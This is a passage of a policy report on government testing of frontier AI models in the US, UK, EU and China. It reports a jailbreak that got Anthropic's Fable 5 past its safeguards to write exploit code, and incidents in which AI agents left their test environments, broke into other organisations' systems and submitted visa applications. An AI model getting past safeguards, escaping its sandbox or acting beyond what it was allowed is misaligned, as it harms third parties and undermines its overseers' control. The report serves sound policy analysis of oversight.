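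Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that this defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give people outside the company a reason to trust a model. But the order's stated purpose is security rather than public reassurance, and a secret test can improve security if the developer fixes what the testers find. The article is more convincing when it argues that the government should hide details that would help an attacker, but has no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for an evaluation. Without these, a developer cannot prepare for the test. Publishing the exact score that triggers a designation might tempt developers to aim just below it, but publishing the kinds of ability that count would carry little risk.

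### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of checks on themselves, but the accord does not give the government access to any model. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers at length.

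In the first layer, each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to meet to set common standards, and the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

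The accord leaves the companies a lot of freedom. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Auditors judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and at first the company itself decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The minimum standards that the companies have promised by 31 January 2027 could fix this if they are demanding. The board committees are also due to meet by that date to review compliance, although in the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting.

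Trump has described the promises as "morally binding", and they appear to have had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators will get access, depending on the task, to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and the engineers who did the work. OpenAI cited the accord as one reason for signing, but it was also under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in and a lawsuit by the state of California, so the accord may not have been the main reason. The agreements show that a developer can offer outsiders much deeper access than CAISI is publicly known to have.

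The accord and the CAISI agreements also have different members, so a company that has joined one has not necessarily accepted the duties of the other. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements in May.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump established a task force to coordinate the administration's AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and a senior defence official. The task force has 120 days, but sources disagree about the start date. MeriTalk (2026) links the 120 days to the task force's founding, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets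 to work* (Gold, 2026) counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, when the members adopted a charter, which would make it 12 February. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House described the group as formally established for 120 days at that meeting, which supports the later date.

At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models and accountability for what they do. It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a working group to see that companies carry out the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

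The committee on incident reporting could matter most for testing. It is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The need for this became clear when it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk reports that Clayton cited the case as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The administration strongly prefers voluntary measures, but within weeks of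 the accord it was considering making at least one of them compulsory.

### Britain's institute

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, but it has had more time to build relationships and publishes more of its work. The British government set it up in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, a large sum for a body of its kind. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its money comes from the government rather than the developers it tests.

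The institute began working with the leading developers before most other governments had staff for this work. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. It has since published reports on token budgets, GPT-6 Astra and its own security incident in July 2026. The last report was embarrassing for the institute, which is good evidence that it does not publish only favourable findings.

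Developers have practical reasons to cooperate. The institute employs specialists who find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. A test by a respected government body also gives a developer some credibility. According to CBS News, Altman told Axios in September that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

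But no British statute entitles the institute to a model. It cannot demand an early version, extend a test or delay a release. It also has to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer that disliked a report could send its next model late or not at all. The reports on Astra and other models suggest that this risk has not silenced the institute, though outsiders cannot know what it left out. The lack of a legal right became more awkward in September 2026, when the White House asked to review new American models before UK AISI does. If developers agree, Britain can object but cannot compel them to provide the models.

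### The two countries compared

The six features from the first section show where the arrangements differ. The table leaves out the White House Accord because the Accord does not provide for government testing.

| Feature | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agreement with the developer | NSA director finds that cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Agreement with the developer |
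| Depth of access | Often a model with reduced safeguards or none; full terms unpublished | Unpublished | Varies; some tests with safety filters off |
| Timing | Before and after release; length unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release; no period set in law |
| Who sees the results | The developer and federal agencies; no provision for public reporting in the 2024 agreements | The government, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Developers, security agencies and foreign counterparts; public reports on some tests |
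| After a bad result | The developer decides | The developer decides; no licence or clearance | The developer decides |
| Who pays | US federal budget | Existing US appropriations | British government budget |

The biggest difference is who sees the results. British members of parliament can read about some of the dangers that government testers found, but the American public cannot even find out which models were reviewed under the executive order. The order also allows trusted partners to use a model between testing and release to repair their systems. Britain's arrangement has no comparable written provision, although UK AISI shares findings with the country's cyber defenders.

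The formal consequences of a bad test result are almost the same in both countries, but an American developer negotiates with a government that has already forced one company to suspend access to a model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary policy. They could push companies to take part, or make them wary of showing the government a model that might alarm it, and one case is not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

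### The case for voluntary access

The first argument for voluntary testing is speed. The agencies designed the American framework in 60 days. Gottheimer's bill to make reviews compulsory only reached the House in November 2026, and if it passed, the Commerce Department would still have to write the regulations. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects to be hard even after large Democratic gains in the November elections. So for the next two years, models in the United States that aren't tested voluntarily may often not be tested at all.

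Another argument is that companies are more candid when they do not fear punishment. A developer that expected a fine or a ban might hand over only the legal minimum and have lawyers sit in on every call. Under the current agreements, developers give CAISI models without safeguards and let it test unreleased systems. This openness is impressive and worth keeping, but it does not show that compulsion would make developers less open, because neither country has tried compulsory testing. The task force's interest in compulsory incident reports suggests that officials do not think companies will always be candid voluntarily.

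Flexibility is an advantage because officials can revise a benchmark when it becomes too easy for models, and CAISI could renegotiate its agreements without waiting for a new law. But the government can change the terms just as easily for worse reasons, and outsiders would not notice if the terms are secret.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

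Five of the leading American developers currently have agreements with CAISI, which makes the first gap look smaller. But a developer has the strongest reason to skip a test when it is behind schedule or suspects that the result will be bad. A good record of participation in ordinary times is therefore weak evidence that developers would take part when testing matters most. Companies also do not have to disclose whether they took part in a review, so the public might not learn that one had stopped.

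The second gap already exists to some extent, since the order covers only cyber abilities. CAISI's broader tests could fill it, but the terms are unpublished, so it is impossible to check how well the two programmes fit together. The third gap is less serious if the government gets the full 30 days. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice and much longer than the week that outside testers have sometimes had. But the order does not guarantee anything close to the full period.

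The research service also raises two problems that a compulsory system would share. Federal systems that hold details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies. The order also relies on existing money, and the Treasury made no specific request for the new clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. A shortage of testers would be much more visible if a law required every frontier model to pass a government test, because models would have to wait for release. Under a voluntary arrangement, an overworked agency can test less, and companies can still release their models.

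Voluntary agreements have done better at giving testers access to models than at settling what happens after the tests. The known agreements work as long as the developer accepts the findings and has time to act on them. If the testers think a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the developer still decides whether to release it.

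## What can a government compel a developer to do?

The voluntary agreements let a developer overrule its testers, but in June 2026 the US government imposed its own decision on a developer through export-control law that Congress had not written for hosted AI models. The European Union has established powers over models by statute, California and New York require developers to disclose information, and China makes companies assess and register their public chatbots. None of these laws gives a government a general right to test every frontier model before release.

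### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

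Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, notes that he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

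Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that certain exports now require a licence, effective immediately. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They usually concern particular buyers, such as firms that may be helping a weapons programme. Just Security describes an order covering every foreign national as unprecedented.

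The order also applied inside the United States because of a rule on deemed exports. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, US law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick's letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have fixed the problem.

American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a sales tool or coding program that sent requests to Fable could put its owner in breach if a foreign employee used it.

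### What the two sides said about the weakness

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and the main source for the government's side. Sacks said the trick gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that they turned to export controls only when the company refused.

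Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the trick amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which were minor and already known. After two more weeks of review, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

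If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the exploit in Amazon's report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the comparison covers only the examples in that report. Fable is essentially Mythos behind filters, so officials could reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap would soon find a larger one. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests too, and that Amazon's trick bypassed only this extra margin of blocking.

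Even the government's motive is uncertain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this. If it was the real concern, a better filter on Fable would have done little to address it.

### How the models came back

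On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable remained unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick explaining that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners.

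Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers the next day. The new classifier also blocks ordinary coding work more often, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found basic biology questions censored.

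According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the order.

Anthropic also published four undertakings to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic staff to help during the tests.
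- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes so that they can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic's offer of staff and compute is useful, since government testers often lack both. But the company set no dates or amounts, and it acknowledges that the list mixes new proposals with things it was already doing.

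### Whether export law covers a hosted model

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown examine in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is a strange basis for the order, which also covered Canadians and Danes.

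A more basic difficulty is that when someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only questions and answers cross the border. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it.

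The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign company collects enough of a model's answers to train its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can also work backwards from them to something like their source code.

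Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government's case. He thinks an answer containing, for example, instructions for a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify controls on some answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

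No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The Commerce Department could therefore try the same theory again. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announces the department's November rule on remote access. That rule covers chips and servers and does not settle the status of hosted models.

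### A power to recall without published criteria

The June order's one great advantage was speed. It took a widely used model off the market within hours, which no testing agreement could have done. If a model really were helping people shut down hospitals, a government would want that power.

But neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell from the letter what would trigger the next one. Hoefer describes two standards that a government might apply. Under an incremental-risk standard, it restricts a model only if the model gives an adversary something that other tools do not. This is fairer to developers but requires officials to know what every other model can do. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models have it. This is easier to apply but could catch nearly every frontier model.

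The order doesn't fit either an incremental-risk standard or a capability-based one very well. If Anthropic is right about what other models could do, the first standard would have left Fable on sale, and the second would have removed GPT-5.5 too. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The most charitable explanation is that officials feared the weakness was worse than it looked and acted before they could be sure. That would be a sensible reason for a pause of a few days. But an emergency power should require officials to give reasons, and it should have an expiry date, whereas Lutnick's order applied "until further notice".

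The order also received little internal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that models were assessed elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and cited CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

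Export control is also an odd way to make a model safe. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable unrepaired to all Americans, including criminals. The order worked only because Anthropic hosted the models itself. If it had published the weights, officials could not have cut off access.

The case has nevertheless left developers in the United States less free to decline "voluntary" government requests. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government preview was mandated. Kessler, the head of export control, told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in Executive Order 14409.

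Anthropic proposes a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In the meantime, it is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same. The scale could give officials a standard to cite, but the companies it would restrain are writing it, and they have not yet proposed a score at which a model should be taken off the market.

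### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act is much slower and more legalistic. It sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

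Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer informally before sending a request.

If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent scientific panel that advises it. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then appoint outside experts and demand access through an API (the interface through which programs use a model) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has this legal right to test. But Article 92 does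 not specify how much access a developer must give, so a developer could still dispute whether it has to provide, for example, a version without safeguards.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

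Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure, or giving false or incomplete information. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

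Anthropic had none of these protections on 12 June. But a regulator that has to go through requests, consultations and hearings would struggle to stop a dangerous model within a day. The Act also lets developers release a model without waiting for the AI Office. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice promise to send the office a safety report on a new model before they release it in the EU, but they don't need its approval. The Commission's strongest powers therefore matter mostly after customers have the model.

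### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had answered and the office was still studying their replies in early November.

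By then the Commission was also looking at the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and a duty to report does not help much with incidents the developer has not noticed.

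It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed its reach. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests "in real world conditions". A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

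This is a sensible policy, but the wording of the Act does not obviously support it. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market, and a break-in does not do that. The clause about real-world tests doesn't help much either, because the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and attacking Hugging Face was not the intended purpose of OpenAI's agents. The Commission may have a better case if it can show that a company that already sells models in Europe assessed its risks badly.

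Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. An investigation could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law, and it has yet to show how it would use its right to evaluate a model.

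### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

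The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which most government testing misses. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that harms only computer systems might not qualify.

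New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final law does not include that ban.

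The attorneys general of California and New York can sue developers. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though the publicity might cost them more.

Neither law allows state officials to test a model before release or to hold it back. Both laws depend on the developer's account of its own work, and a state has few ways to check whether a published risk assessment was any good. But the laws give outsiders something to check a company's conduct against. Federal testers could also use the record to ask why a company's summary looks better than their own results.

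### China's filing and assessment rules

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. An April 2024 notice from the regulator requires products to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A filing is formally just a record, but because a public chatbot cannot easily operate without a number, in practice it works much like approval.

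TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, explains what the assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

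The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The test mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public, and was not designed to measure how well a model can hack or help make a weapon. A 90% pass mark would also fail to catch rare but catastrophic answers, because a model that gave one in every 10,000 responses would almost certainly pass.

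Beyond the test, Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain the sources and size of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. Officials can also order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. But Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore build a very capable model for its own use without filing anything under these rules.

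### Should governments have a right to test before release?

Britain has discussed this question most directly. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, but that UK AISI already got early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, AI agents attacked outside systems during tests at OpenAI and UK AISI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government still defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. The article also argued that more such incidents could strengthen the case for one.

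The July incidents are a weak argument for this law. Requiring developers to submit models for testing before release would not have prevented accidents that happened during tests, and more tests with live internet access could produce more of them. Rules for safe testing, or earlier access to models that companies use internally, would address the problem more directly.

There are better arguments for a statutory right. Narayan's list has only three companies, and a law would also cover developers that had never agreed to take part. It would delay competitors equally, so a careful company would not lose weeks to one that skipped the test. UK AISI could also publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model.

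In the United States, the strongest argument for a compulsory testing law comes from the Fable case, in which the government used coercion on disputed legal grounds and with no public standard. The case weakens the usual objection that such a law would replace a cooperative system with a coercive one. A statute could limit the government's power as well as confirm it, for example by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. A developer might therefore prefer a law, and Anthropic says it does.

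The first objection to a legal duty is that it would be hard to define. As eWeek points out, a British law would have to specify whether officials test the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with a login to a power company, and developers change the product around a model every few weeks. Testers could not keep up if the law covered every new combination, but a law that covered only new base models would miss many of the dangerous combinations.

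A government with too few staff might also respond to pressure to clear a queue of models by approving them after a superficial check. That could be worse than no check, because customers would take the approval seriously.

Britain also has less leverage than America or the EU. Most of the developers it wants to test are American, and a company that disliked the terms could release its model in Britain late or not at all. British users would then lose a useful product, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against British targets. Voluntary access has so far let UK AISI examine models that a law might have kept out of the country. This risk is a good reason for Britain to be cautious about such a law, but a much weaker one for the United States, where most of the companies are based.

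The American AI Security Act, which reached the House a week after the November elections, would create the right that Britain is still debating. It would let developers go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects them from an understaffed agency, but it also means that Congress could make the law ineffective by not paying for testers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

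A legislature could also separate the right to test from the power to block a release. A law that guaranteed testers a few weeks with the model, a version without safeguards and the developer's own results would fix the main weakness of voluntary access. It would not require officials to agree first on how much danger is acceptable. Blocking a release does require that agreement, because without a standard it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. In June, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order against Anthropic, with which he was already in a dispute over military use of its models. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but Anthropic had no good way to find out because there were no published criteria.

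## Who should carry out the tests?

A government with a legal right to test models would still need people qualified to do it. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and many of the people who know most about weapons and foreign hackers work for agencies that can't publish what they find. Testers also have to be willing to report bad results about companies whose cooperation, and sometimes money, they need.

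### Five possible testers

A civilian science institute, such as CAISI or UK AISI, is a government body with technical staff but no spying or military mission of its own. An intelligence or defence agency, such as the NSA, has such a mission. A government-sponsored research centre, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is a non-profit organisation that works mainly for the state under a long-term contract. An accredited private auditor is a firm approved by a public body and usually paid by the company it audits. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its models and staff.

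| Tester | Skill | Access to state secrets | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian science institute | Broad experience of testing models, though developers can pay specialists more | Mostly through other agencies | Takes no fees from developers, but ministers can change its role and it may need developers' goodwill | Fast if it already has tools and an agreement | Public money for a permanent staff |
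| Intelligence or defence agency | Strong on hacking and foreign threats, weaker elsewhere | Direct | Free of developers, but has its own uses for a powerful model | Fast on familiar threats; security checks slow hiring | Public money, often in secret budgets |
| Government-sponsored research centre | Experienced engineers, probably fewer frontier-model specialists | Staff with clearances and secure buildings | Free of developers, but depends on the agency that sponsors it | Slow to begin new work, quicker once a contract exists | Public money, on top of the deciding agency's own costs |
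| Accredited private auditor | Can pay market salaries; quality varies | Usually little | Weak if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Can grow with demand | The developer usually pays |
| Embedded evaluator | Detailed knowledge of one company's systems | Usually little, though it sees company secrets | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Fastest once inside | A small team, but one for each developer |

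The NSA may not be fully independent as a tester. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful to it whether or not the model is safe to release. There is no public evidence that this has influenced its judgement of any model, but the tests and results are classified, so outsiders would not know if it had.

Private testers have conflicts of interest too, and these can appear suddenly. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, chose the data company Scale AI to help design tests and run them for developers, who could decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that government testing would be slow and expensive and would probably not meet demand. That may be right, but Scale also sold training data to AI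 developers. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of the company.

A government can use more than one kind of tester. The state's own specialists are the obvious choice to test for weapons-related abilities, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Embedded evaluators are better placed to observe how a model behaves during training and internal use, which pre-release tests miss. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which requires less secret knowledge and research talent. Settling who decides what result is acceptable is harder than choosing the testers.

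### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA both setting the standard and judging models against it under Executive Order 14409, because no outside expert could catch an error. For example, if the benchmark measured the wrong skills, the agency could keep passing dangerous models without knowing it.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint government-sponsored research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates are Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a centre run by MITRE, and another run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement follows FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies decide whether to authorise them.

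These centres would be independent of AI developers, but the federation's own criticism calls for a different kind of independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors the centre the federation names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking its main customer's work. A centre with a civilian sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would probably be better.

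The order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. This proposal is easier to accept than the first, because a hospital network or electricity company could learn whether it qualifies without anyone revealing a test question.

Secrecy is the best argument against outside assessors. Every additional organisation that holds the benchmark gives spies another place to steal it from, and an attacker could learn from a stolen benchmark which abilities worry the United States most. But the proposed centres already handle classified work in secure buildings, so the added risk seems modest.

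A more practical objection is delay, but how much delay there would be depends on what the assessors check. Reviewing the result for every model would add a step before the 30-day access period begins, while reviewing the benchmark itself once or twice a year would not make any developer wait. Reviewing the benchmark and a sample of past decisions would catch most systematic errors and take much less time than checking every result.

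OpenAI has proposed a different separation. The day after Trump signed the order, it called for compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but without giving regulators the power to decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online (2026). CAISI would carry out the assessments. Its testers would not have to defend a ban, which would perhaps make them more candid. The proposal would avoid concentrating power in a single agency, but no agency could stop a release, and the decision would stay with the company that profits from it.

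### The audit laws

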